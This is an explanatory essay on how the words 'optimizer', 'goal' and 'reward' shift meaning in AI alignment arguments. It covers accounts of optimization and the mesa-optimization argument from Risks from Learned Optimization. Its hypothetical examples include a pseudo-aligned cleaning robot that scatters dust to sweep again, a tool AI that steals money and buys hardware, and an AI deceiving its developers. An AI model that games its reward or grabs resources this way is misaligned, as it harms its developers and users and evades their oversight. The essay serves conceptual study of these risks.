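# Shifting meanings of "optimizer", "goal" and "reward" in AI alignment arguments

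## What equivocation is and how to test an argument for it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of its theory is about predicting what a trained system will try to do once people use it. That theory relies heavily on the words "optimizer", "goal" and "reward", each of which has at least two meanings. For instance, something can count as an optimizer because of its effects or because it runs a search internally. Researchers disagree about how many alignment arguments depend on switching from one meaning to another.

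Logicians call such a slide equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry defines it as an argument that exploits an ambiguous term by using it at least twice, first with one meaning and then with another. *Part Two* of a University of Minnesota textbook on reasoning gives an example. A university announced that its library holdings had grown by 25 percent in four years, from 4 million volumes to 5 million. The counts were probably honest, and the arithmetic is right. But someone overheard a library worker say that the staff had begun to include free government publications. If so, "volumes" covered more kinds of material in the second count than in the first, and the two counts don't show that the holdings grew by 25 percent.

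The library's argument could still be repaired. If the librarians could show that the government publications came to only a few thousand items, then nearly all the growth would be real and the conclusion would roughly hold. An added claim like this, which links one sense of a word to the other, is called a bridging premise. It turns an equivocation into an argument that people can check, in this case by counting the government publications.

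An argument doesn't equivocate just because it contains an ambiguous word. Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, gives the example of a biology teacher who argues that bats are mammals, that bats fly, and that some mammals therefore fly. The teacher has done nothing wrong, even though "bat" is ambiguous. If the second premise were "bats have handles", no single reading of "bat" would leave the speaker with reasons for both premises. For Stoneham, equivocation is therefore a fault in the arguer's reasons and not in the logic, so inspecting the argument won't always reveal it. In subtle cases both premises sound fine, and the only way to find out is to ask for the reasons behind each one. An arguer accused of equivocation can respond by giving reasons for every premise under the same reading.

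A reader can test an argument for equivocation by reading every premise in one sense of the word and checking which premises still have support, then repeating this with the other sense. If every premise has support under the same sense, the argument does not equivocate, though it may have other faults. If neither sense supports them all, each reading shows which premise needs a further argument to connect the two senses. The Minnesota textbook instead recommends reading each premise in whichever sense makes it plausible, then observing that the conclusion no longer follows. This is kinder to the speaker, but it shows only that the conclusion does not follow, whereas keeping to one sense shows what someone would still need to find out.

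### The machine learning that the arguments assume

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Training sets them. The developers choose a loss, a formula that measures how bad the network's output was on a given piece of data: for a language model, typically, how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

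$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slope and $\eta$ for the step size. Training repeats this step many times. Usually the loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give identical outputs get identical losses, even if they compute those outputs differently.

Reinforcement learning applies when there is no correct answer to copy. The network acts, in a game or on a coding task, and some process scores the result with a number, the reward. What this trains is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, or more exactly to the probability of each action. The simplest version of the update is

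$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,R\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward that followed. A positive reward makes the action just taken more likely in that situation, a larger reward makes it more likely still, and a reward of zero changes nothing. So $R$ is a multiplier on a change to the parameters. The equation works in the same way whether or not the network has any internal representation of $R$.

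Deployment follows training and is the stage when people use the system for real work. Normally, no loss or reward updates the parameters during deployment, so the system's behaviour depends on the values they had when training ended.

A utility function comes from decision theory. It assigns a number $U(o)$ to each outcome $o$, with higher numbers for outcomes that the decision-maker prefers. An ideal decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility, $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$, which is an average over outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Theorists can ascribe a utility function to anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways, without assuming that the person has the numbers stored anywhere. Writers on alignment sometimes use "the objective" both for a utility function, which describes the chooser's own preferences, and for a loss, which is a formula that developers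 apply to a system from outside.

### Two senses of each word

| Word | Sense that makes no claim about the system's insides | Sense that does make one |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | By behaviour: its effects reliably push the world toward some outcome, whatever happens inside it | By internal search: it compares candidate outputs or plans against an objective represented inside it |
| Goal | Attributed: an observer ascribes it because it predicts what the system does | Represented: a target encoded inside the system that causes its choices |
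| Reward | Training signal: the number that scales changes to the parameters | Objective: the thing an agent tries to get |

People confuse the two senses of a word partly because both can apply to one system at once. The risky step in each row is inferring the claim on the right from the claim on the left. Developers can usually establish the left-hand claim by watching behaviour or reading the training code, but the right-hand claim tends to be the one that worries people.

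A short argument of a kind common in discussions of alignment shows the test at work:

1. Training yields systems that score well, so trained systems are optimizers.
2. Optimizers pursue an objective held inside them.
3. So trained systems hold an objective inside them.

If we first define "optimizer" by behaviour, premise 1 is reasonable, at least under training conditions, because training selected for high scores. But premise 2 loses its support. A program can play noughts and crosses from a table that lists a good move for each of the game's few thousand positions. It never loses, and its play reliably steers games away from defeat. But it only looks up a row in the table. It doesn't compare candidate moves, and no entry in the table represents winning.

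In the second sense, an "optimizer" is a system that searches internally, which is roughly how "Risks from Learned Optimization" used the word in 2019. Premise 2 is then true by definition, but premise 1 loses its support, because a high score is evidence about outputs, and the table gets a perfect score without any search. Neither sense supports both premises. Someone who takes premise 1 in the first sense and premise 2 in the second has two true premises and a conclusion that does not follow from them.

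One could repair the argument by adding a premise such as "on tasks of a certain kind, the networks that score well are those that search against an objective they represent". The conclusion then follows for those tasks, and the dispute becomes a factual one about whether the premise is true. The premise is false for noughts and crosses. It is more plausible for a task with far too many situations to list in a table, though a network might still do well there by using many rules of thumb. Supporting the premise would require looking inside real networks or explaining why training should favour search over the alternatives. A weaker premise, that such networks usually search, would support a correspondingly weaker conclusion.

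Even the repaired argument shows only that the system has *an* objective. It is a separate claim that this objective matches the loss, the reward, or what the developers wanted, and the word "objective" makes that claim easy to assume without noticing.

### Programs with parts named "GOAL"

Complaints about this sort of vocabulary are older than modern machine learning. In April 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published a memo called "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" in a newsletter for AI researchers. Paine (2009), a blog post with the same title, describes the three habits that McDermott ridiculed and admitted to having himself. The first was assuming that everything would be solved if program modules could communicate with each other in natural language. The second was listing the faults of a program's first version as though that amounted to having written the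 second version. The third, which people still cite, was using what McDermott called a wishful mnemonic, a name for a part of a program that describes what its author hopes it does.

McDermott's examples were "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Naming a routine for its purpose is good practice in ordinary software, where the task is well understood and anyone can check whether the code performs it. Nobody in 1976 had a program that understood anything, so using the label assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls his main loop "UNDERSTAND" "is (until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is likely to mislead himself most of all. He suggested renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

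The same test works on the argument about optimizers. If we replace "optimizer" with the meaningless label "G0034", the premise becomes "Training yields G0034s", which supports no conclusion about inner objectives until someone adds what a G0034 does.

Mitchell considers the obvious defence that experts know these words are shorthand. When DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said that the goal of AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, was to beat the best human players, its engineers did not suppose that the program had goals in the way people do. Mitchell answers that shorthand misleads the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. AlphaGo is an awkward example for her, though, because it searched through possible moves and rated positions by its estimated chance of winning. It therefore had something close to a represented goal, even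 though "goal" was looser than a technical description would have been.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, applied McDermott's complaint to his own field. *Dreams of AI alignment* (Turner, 2024) quotes the memo and then lists suspect terms, among them "agent", "optimal", "utility", "outer optimizer" and "inner goal". The list includes "objectives" for cases where a writer conflates a loss function with something that strongly controls how an AI makes choices, the slip described above. It also includes the phrase "AIs are incentivized to" when the writer is talking about reward. Turner thinks the phrase reverses the causation, because reward changes the AI and the AI probably does not pursue the reward, as he argued in 2022. He grants that some of the terms are useful and that people need them to communicate. He advises replacing them at least in private thought, for instance by thinking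 of an "optimal" policy as one that has settled into equilibrium under its training updates.

The essay also makes a much larger claim in passing, that "a lot of the case for AI accident risk" comes down to subtle word games.

### Faulty words or faulty inferences

In a good reply in the comments below the essay, one reader wrote that by "expectation" he meant a weighted average over a probability distribution, that he was not confused about this, and that he did not want to add a disclaimer every time. He proposed policing arguments instead of language. If a loose term produces a bad step, a critic should be able to spell out what the term means and show where the step fails. Until then, the critic should assume that the speaker knows what he means.

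This is right as a matter of logic, as Stoneham's example of the biology teacher shows. Banning the word "bat" would not have improved anyone's understanding of zoology, because a loose word does harm only when a step in the argument depends on it.

Turner answered that he treats a loaded word as evidence of confusion, not proof, and that he usually objects only after talking with someone and finding errors that mirror the vocabulary. He also estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to these word games. That is one person's guess about his own past, but it deserves some weight because he knew the technical meanings. Stoneham's account also makes his complaint more plausible. Stoneham argues that equivocation can happen in thought, when someone's reasons for a belief support a slightly different one. Using a single word for both beliefs would help hide the difference, so a policy of waiting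 for a bad step before objecting works only if somebody notices the step.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) quotes another scholar, Rehak, for the view that specialists can use such terms among themselves without harm, and that trouble begins when the terms reach audiences who lack the context. Turner's experience counts against the first part of this view, since the people he describes as misled were in the field. The paper adds that ambiguity can benefit a speaker, who can use "agent" with its rich everyday meaning and then, when challenged, retreat to the technical one, which implies less. Fixing one meaning and holding the speaker to it prevents that retreat.

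Replacing words also has drawbacks. One commenter objected that nobody has a satisfying account of "agency" yet, so swapping it for "trained by reinforcement learning" gives a false sense of precision and loses what people were trying to point at. Another, who posts under the name "mesaoptimizer" and no longer endorses the term, still thought that vague words can hold useful information as long as nobody equivocates on them. A third recommended asking for an example instead of a definition, because people often define a word differently from how they use it. Someone who says that unbounded optimization leads to a takeover might give the example of an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. A critic can then ask whether anything like current AI would "want" in that sense. Once the example shows which sense the speaker has in mind, the critic can use the substitution test to check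 whether the other premises hold in that sense.

The larger claim, about the case for accident risk, drew the strongest objections. A commenter pointed out that showing the field's terms to be misleading is not much evidence that its arguments depend on them. Turner and the commenter then discussed an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that training AI systems by reward could lead them to take control from humans. Turner thought the argument relied heavily on the word "reward" when predicting what goals a system would pursue in deployment. The commenter replied that the argument works just as well if "reward" is replaced throughout with "thing that resulted in reinforcement".

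The swap does show that the argument can keep one meaning throughout. It also exposes a bridging premise about how training generalizes, namely that a trained system may come to pursue whatever led to its reinforcement, or something correlated with it. That premise needs its own supporting reasons. Turner's underlying complaint is that without the suggestive word, it is harder to justify favouring this hypothesis over others. After the swap, the complaint is still grounds for asking for those reasons.

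## Bottle caps, thermostats and chess programs as tests of the word "optimizer"

Using "optimizer" with a single meaning requires a definition that sorts real cases correctly. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) showed that this is harder than it seems. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, worried that programmers might put optimizers into their code without realizing it. For instance, reinforcement learning might produce a network that internally picks the actions that score best on its own measure. If that measure tracked the reward during training but not in deployment, the network could cause outcomes nobody wanted. Filan therefore wanted a definition that someone could check by reading an algorithm, without running it.

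Filan considered a simple definition, under which a system optimizes some quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random instead. A bottle cap meets this definition, because without it the water in the bottle would evaporate or spill. Filan thinks it is wrong to say that the cap optimizes for keeping water in, because the cap is just a rigid object and the optimizer was whoever designed it. He credits the example to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher.

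Filan also discusses his own liver. If it stopped working he couldn't earn money, and it is hard to think of anything a liver could do, with the rest of his body unchanged, that would make him much richer. So by the simple definition his liver optimizes his bank balance. The liver is a better counterexample than the bottle cap, which one can dismiss as too simple to need the word "optimizer". A commenter proposed that such objects are at least "downstream" of something that optimizes the quantity, but Filan replied that this would put the Earth's crust downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns.

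The simple definition also leaves out some optimizers, as Filan argued in a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He adapted a thought experiment that philosophers use to ask whether people are responsible for acts they could not have avoided. For example, a chess program might have an equally strong program standing by to take over if it fails. Removing or scrambling the first program would not change who wins, so the definition excludes it, even though it searches for good moves while it runs.

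Filan's clear case of optimization is gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. He could see from the algorithm that each step improves the objective a little, and he concluded that a good definition should refer to a system's internal details. He didn't have such a definition, and when he later reviewed his post, he knew of nobody who did.

### Four accounts of optimization

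Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, had proposed a way to measure optimization from its results. It needs a list of possible outcomes and an ordering of them by preference. When the outcomes are equally likely, the formula is

$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as preferred as the actual one}}$$

and otherwise probabilities replace the counts. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. Suppose that a room could end up in any of 32 equally likely temperature bands and a thermostat keeps it in the one its owner likes best. That is 5 bits. A neighbour who prefers 15 of the other bands would count 16 outcomes as at least as good, so by the neighbour's preferences the same thermostat exerts 1 bit. The number also depends on what would have happened without any optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*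 (2023) allows this baseline to be either what we expect if we don't act or what we expect from some default action.

The measure is useful for comparing how much different processes achieve, but not for explaining how they achieve it. Yudkowsky adds the condition that an optimizer must have no better description that leaves out optimization. A coin that always lands heads hits a narrow target, but it fails this condition because we can just say that it always lands heads. The condition also rules out the bottle cap, but it makes the answer depend on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts this, and remarks that a sufficiently powerful mind could model human brains like the moving parts of a machine. Filan rejected it because he wanted a definition that still worked for someone who has an algorithm's source code and can compute what it will do.

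*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar elements for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Under this definition, a system's inputs and outputs alone don't determine whether it is an optimizer. The paper describes a bottle cap as something that people have optimized but that doesn't optimize anything itself, and it puts image classifiers, in general, in the same category.

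The paper is about mesa-optimizers, trained networks that themselves meet this definition. Evan Hubinger explained on Filan's podcast AXRP (2021) that he and his co-authors chose the definition because they wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. A network that searches and one that relies on rules of thumb can behave identically in training but differently afterwards. Whatever makes training favour one of them must therefore concern their internals, for instance which is simpler, and a definition based on behaviour doesn't help a researcher study that.

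What counts as "explicitly represented" is less clear. In the same interview, Filan described a maze program written by a bad programmer. A variable named "my_utility" stands for the length of the path, and a function named "my_maximizer" minimizes it, so the program finds the shortest route. Hubinger answered that the real objective is the negative of the one in the code, and that a researcher who could see the names but not the implementation might get it wrong. McDermott had warned about misleading names like these. The objective depends on what the parts do together, so finding it takes interpretation even when the whole program is visible.

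Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied to the paper by dividing optimization into selection and control. A selection process can try out any candidate, gets direct feedback on each one, and is judged only by its final output. A control process steers a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly several routes and keep the best, and each adjustment affects which adjustments are possible next. Demski gives no formal definition of the distinction. He considered treating selection as "offline" optimization, where only the end result counts, but evolution by natural selection, which is a selection process, looks more like online optimization. He ends up half suspecting that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system.

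Demski points out that a controller need not represent any utility function. An observer must either infer one from the controller's behaviour or choose one to measure it by, and there is no correct choice, as with the thermostat's owner and the neighbour. The distinction between selection and control helps us notice when someone judges a controller as though it could undo its mistakes. It doesn't give a way to measure how powerful a controller is, although Demski thinks there might be a measure on which bottle caps score very low and thermostats score high.

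*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an "optimizing system" as a whole physical system, instead of asking which object is the optimizer. Such a system tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so if something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds $\sqrt{2}$ by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the next steps move it back towards $\sqrt{2}$, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Flint says that any starting number will do, which isn't quite right, though he also says that every basin has an edge. From $-1$ the program settles on $-\sqrt{2}$, and from 100, with his step size of 0.001, it overshoots by more each time.

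This account suits questions about how hard a process would be to stop or divert. Flint replies to the liver example that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. But the account is very broad, and even a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system. A reviewer complained that pandemics and runaway global warming would qualify too, although they need very different remedies from AI. The reviewer thought the account left out learning, which lets an agent steer many kinds of world without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

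### Five items under the four accounts

Demski classified all five items below. Yudkowsky did not go through them, and Flint did not discuss the thermostat or the chess program, so all of Yudkowsky's entries and those two of Flint's are inferred from their accounts of optimization.

| Item | Optimization power | Internal search | Selection or control | Optimizing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Some bits, but a simpler description will do | No | Neither: no real sensors or actuators | No: spilled water doesn't return |
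| Thermostat | Some bits, but a simpler description will do | No, even if it stores a target | Control | Yes, together with heater and room |
| Plant | Yes, unless the observer can predict its growth mechanically | No | Control | Yes, together with soil and air |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes, for an observer who can predict the win but not the moves | Yes | Control of the game, by selection among moves | Yes, if it reaches won positions against varied play |
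| Gradient descent | Yes, if low loss is the preference | Yes | Selection | Yes, together with the computer, when it converges |

All four accounts can exclude the bottle cap, but they would not all treat a more intelligent cap the same way. One commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on the bottle. If nobody disturbs it, it holds in the same water as an ordinary cap and scores the same number of bits. It behaves differently only when somebody tries to remove it, and Flint's account is designed to capture that kind of difference. One gap in the account is that Flint requires the target set to be smaller than the basin, which seems to exclude an AI that guards a chess set against anyone who tries to disturb it but would do nothing once a piece had moved.

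The 2019 definition requires both search and a represented goal, and an ordinary thermostat has only the second. It stores a target temperature, and that stored number causes it to switch the heating on or off. Demski's missile is a harder case. It might track its target in a simple model of the world and compute its course from formulas, though he isn't sure that real missiles work like this. Such a missile would have no "goal" in the 2019 sense, even though it would steer towards a target it represents. Inferring "this network has no represented goal" from "this network is not an optimizer" is therefore an equivocation, as the more familiar inference in the other direction can be.

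Defining an optimizer as anything that behaves as if it had a goal would be no better. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize its behavioural objective, and they concede that arguably even a brick has one. A bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but saying so tells us nothing. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. When Filan asked about thermostats on AXRP, Hubinger called them an edge case. He was unsure at first whether anything so simple had even a behavioural objective, but then agreed that thermostats probably have one without having an internal objective.

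Plants are the most important of these examples for alignment. A tree cut down to the base of its trunk can grow a new one. Flint counts the tree as a robust optimizing system, but he can't find a part of it that does the optimizing. He rules out the DNA because damaging it in a few cells makes little difference, and a strand of DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants aren't trying to achieve anything and only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. These claims are compatible. The dispute is over which property should worry us, and that depends on the danger in question. Planning to deceive one's developers presumably requires something like search, but persistently pushing the world in a bad direction doesn't. Demski objects that the definition in the 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization" excludes powerful controllers that could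 do the latter. He thinks they could be severely misaligned without ever planning to turn on anyone, though he warns that nobody understands such systems well enough to be confident. The paper leaves room for this objection in a footnote, which assumes that search is enough to produce coherent objectives but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

The chess program is an optimizer by everyone's definition, since it steers a single game by comparing many possible moves. But a program that scores positions poorly can search thoroughly and still lose the actual game, because its search only finds moves that look good in its own model. Conversely, the lookup table for noughts and crosses controls the game without any search.

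People agree less about whether gradient descent is an optimizer than the table suggests, because the answer depends on what "search" means. Gradient descent normally adjusts a single set of parameters rather than choosing among rival candidates. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) reports that most people would call certain algorithms search, such as the tree search in game-playing programs, but that they disagree about gradient descent and evolution. Gradient descent qualifies if "search" is defined broadly as producing candidates, evaluating them and refining the result. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) evidently uses the broad sense, since it counts learning algorithms as optimizers. A critic who looks inside a network for search in the narrow sense, a choice among rival candidates, and finds none has not refuted a claim that uses the broad sense.

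Using Flint's account to define search inside a network doesn't solve this. NicholasKees and janus point to image classifiers, which narrow a huge variety of noisy pictures down to a single label, layer by layer. This is convergence on a small target, but it isn't what people fear when they talk about mesa-optimization. Optimization can also happen without convergence. A program can find the lowest point of a simple curve by solving an equation. It hits the target exactly, so it scores many bits, but it tries no candidates and produces no series of estimates that someone could disturb.

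### A slide from solving problems to steering the world

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, found this ambiguity in a published argument. His *Two senses of optimizer* distinguishes a system that solves an optimization problem from a system that optimizes its environment. His example of only the first is a linear program solver, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under constraints. If someone wired its output to the controls of a simulated world, we would have no reason to expect that world to move in any particular direction. His example of only the second is a simple reinforcement learning agent that stores its policy in a table. It comes to push its environment in a particular direction, but it runs no optimization algorithm internally.

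Skalse criticizes an argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about "tool AI", meaning software that would answer questions or find solutions without acting as an agent. As Skalse reads it, Bostrom argues that a powerful tool would carry out strong optimization in its internal computations, and so might pursue convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any aim. Skalse had seen no good argument for moving from a premise about solving problems to a conclusion about steering the world, and couldn't think of one.

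One of Skalse's commenters argued that every program runs on a physical computer and so always acts on its environment. Skalse answered that a program that solves linear programs is still different from one that optimizes the state of the computer it runs on, and that the first might even solve linear programs better. Hubinger, another commenter, suggested that training could turn a problem-solver into something that steers the world, because gradient descent changes the system from outside.

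The most concrete suggestion was about a tool that searches over possible programs, predicts how soon each would deliver its answer, and runs the quickest. That might be a program that gets onto the internet, steals money and orders better hardware. This gives the argument a real bridging premise, which someone could check against a given design. The same commenter noted that a tool would avoid this particular problem if it ranked programs by a fixed formula for their speed instead of by when the answer would actually arrive. Skalse thought the outcome depends on many specific facts about the design. The repaired argument therefore covers tools that choose programs by their real-world effects, a much smaller class than powerful problem-solvers in general.

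## The 2019 argument that training may produce mesa-optimizers

Skalse had seen no good argument that a system that solves problems would become one that steers the world. "Risks from Learned Optimization", the 2019 paper he co-wrote, describes one way this could happen without anyone intending it. Training might produce a network that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what people have optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Every trained network has a purpose, but it may not have a goal. The training process is the base optimizer, and the loss or reward that the developers chose is the base objective. The mesa-objective is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to rank its options ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta"). "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network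 and doesn't imply a small agent hidden in one part of it.

### The steps and the sense each one needs

| Step | Sense of "optimizer" or "goal" |
|---|---|
| 1. On hard and varied tasks, systems that search while they run have an advantage over systems with fixed rules | Optimizer by internal search |
| 2. Search generalizes to new cases and is a compact way to encode a complicated policy | Optimizer by internal search |
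| 3. Training favours policies that score well and are compact, so it may produce a network that searches | Optimizer by internal search |
| 4. Such a network ranks its options by an objective | Represented goal |
| 5. Training checks outputs, so this objective may differ from the base objective | Represented goal, compared with a formula outside the system |
| 6. In new situations the network competently pursues its own objective, and the difference shows | Represented goal that is also the best summary of behaviour |

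The argument uses each word in only one sense, so it does not equivocate. Its conclusion is also modest. *Risks from Learned Optimization* says that the conditions that lead training to produce mesa-optimizers are "very poorly understood", and that the systems of 2019 were certainly not dangerous mesa-optimizers. The remaining question is how strong the reasons for each step are.

For the first step, Hubinger and colleagues use the measure of optimization in bits. They suppose that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from either of two places. The base optimizer can supply them in advance by tuning the network's rules, or the network can supply them while it runs by selecting good actions. In a varied environment the base optimizer has to spread its tuning over many cases, whereas a network that searches can put all its effort into the case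 it is facing. They model the trade-off as

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

where $N$ is the number of different cases, $P$ is the number of bits that the base optimizer has to spend, $x$ is what the network contributes in each case, and $f(x)$ is what it costs the base optimizer to build a network that can contribute that much.

Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$. With 10 cases, the best choice is $x = 5$, which raises the total for each case from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5, so search hardly helps. With 100 cases, the best choice is $x = 50$, which raises it from 100 bits to 125. With 1,000 cases, the base optimizer should use all 10,000 bits to build a searcher, which raises the total from 10 bits to 100.

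The paper calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that every case needs a completely different policy, which excludes the main alternative to search, rules of thumb that work in many cases. Another problem is that bits measure results, not how the network produces them. A network that calculates its answer from a formula also adapts to each case while it runs, and so contributes bits, but it compares no candidates. The model therefore supports the claim that networks trained on varied tasks will compute their answers case by case. Concluding that they will search internally requires a further premise, and at this step the paper comes closest to switching between the two senses of "optimizer".

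The paper's evidence for that premise comes from games. In 2019 the best programs for Go, chess and shogi used hand-written tree search guided by learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search.

A general procedure for solving mazes may be more compact than a list of every turn in one long maze. A training process that selected the shortest program might therefore find the general procedure, even if it had trained on only one maze. Gradient descent, however, moves in small steps. "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that a half-built search procedure may bring no benefit, in which case gradient descent might never reach the finished one. The paper also predicts that a penalty on a network's running time would discourage search, because the base optimizer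 could save running time by working out good rules in advance.

### An objective that training doesn't check

A network that searches, in the 2019 sense, has an objective by definition, because it needs something to rank candidates by. Whether this matches the base objective depends on what training can detect. If we assume that the network always finds the policy that is best by its mesa-objective, then

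$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

Training selects the parameters $\theta$ by how well the resulting policy $\pi_\theta$ scores on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects that score only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training get the same score.

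For example, suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. A network that maximizes button presses and a network that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. Because of the delay, a careful observer could tell that the reward comes from the lamp. But the two networks behave identically, so training does not favor the one that maximizes lamplight.

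Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective in new situations too, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on the training data. Their example of pseudo-alignment is a cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but if it later finds a way to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do that and sweep again.

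"Risks from Learned Optimization" also explains why a mismatch might be more than a remote possibility. Working out how each action affects the base objective takes computation, which a network can use for planning instead if it pursues a convenient stand-in. In the paper's example, a child who cares only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later before it learned to avoid it, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip that reasoning.

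The last step, in which the mismatch becomes visible, depends on the difference between the mesa-objective and the behavioural objective. The paper describes the behavioural objective as whatever would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward from the behaviour it would explain. This objective is attributed to the network based on its behaviour, while the mesa-objective is represented inside it. The distinction is useful because seeing a network head for red doors does not establish that it represents the goal "reach red doors".

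"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that once training is over, the base objective no longer affects what the network does, so a mesa-optimizer's behaviour comes from its mesa-objective. This holds only if the search works. For example, a network that plans with an internal map that is wrong for larger mazes might keep the same mesa-objective but wander so erratically that nobody could infer a goal from its behaviour. The paper's footnote on whether search is enough for coherent objectives covers this possibility, but later versions of the argument tend to leave it out.

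### Does training select behaviour or internals?

On AXRP, Filan challenged defining optimizers by their internals. He said that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour and that people know little about how networks work inside. So it seemed easier to predict that trained systems would behave as though they were optimizing the objective than to predict that they would search internally.

Hubinger agreed about gradient descent. He saw this as a problem with current machine learning and had spent much of his time on ways to train networks for internal properties as well. But he still defended the internal definition, because networks that behave alike in training can behave differently later. In his example, a network learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. The developers then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network may fail to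 solve them at all, go to the exit, or go skilfully to the arrow. Nothing in its training behaviour distinguishes the last two. The outcome depends on the training process's inductive biases, its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that score equally well.

Filan asked why developers couldn't train on the situations that the network would face in use. Hubinger replied that some difference always remains, if only because the date changes. Continuing to train during deployment doesn't remove the problem, because the network has to act on each new input before anyone can correct it. This matters most when a single action could do irreversible damage.

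Filan's claim is sound if optimizers are defined by their behaviour and conditions stay as they were in training. Hubinger is right that it doesn't cover what happens once those conditions change. However, his example doesn't show that search is the internal property to look for, because a network that had learned good rules of thumb for reaching green things would also go to the arrow.

### Shorter versions of the argument

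People who retell the argument often omit the steps that most need evidence. In online discussions, for example, some argue that predicting human text is very hard without planning, so a language model that predicts it well is probably planning internally. This inference from the model's behaviour to its internals depends on the disputed premise that predicting human text is very hard without planning.

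Other versions make the same argument less cautiously. Ivan Vendrov's essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who thought we could "probably rule out" a trained AI made up of many computations that each respond to particular situations. He argued that search with a simple objective is much more compact. Hubinger and colleagues had said only that compactness would favour search, all else being equal.

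Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) contains a subtler case. Demski imagines training a model to predict upvotes on question-and-answer websites, then using its predictions to fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If the result gave better answers than the websites contain, he would take this as significant evidence that GPT-3 already had "a kind of inner optimizer", because it must have contained those answers without outputting them. He acknowledges that image classifiers also contain more information than they output, and that he had no idea whether GPT-3 searched internally. He isn't equivocating, since he favours a broad definition of "inner optimizer", but a reader with the 2019 definition in mind would treat evidence of hidden ability as evidence of search. Developers have since made language models far more helpful with fine-tuning of roughly this kind,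 but that success alone doesn't show whether the models search.

### From evolution to gradient descent

Much of the argument's appeal comes from an analogy with evolution. Evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well they spread their genes, including through relatives. It produced humans, who plan, but who care more about food and friendship than about the frequency of their genes. Some people choose not to have children. In the analogy, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers with a different objective.

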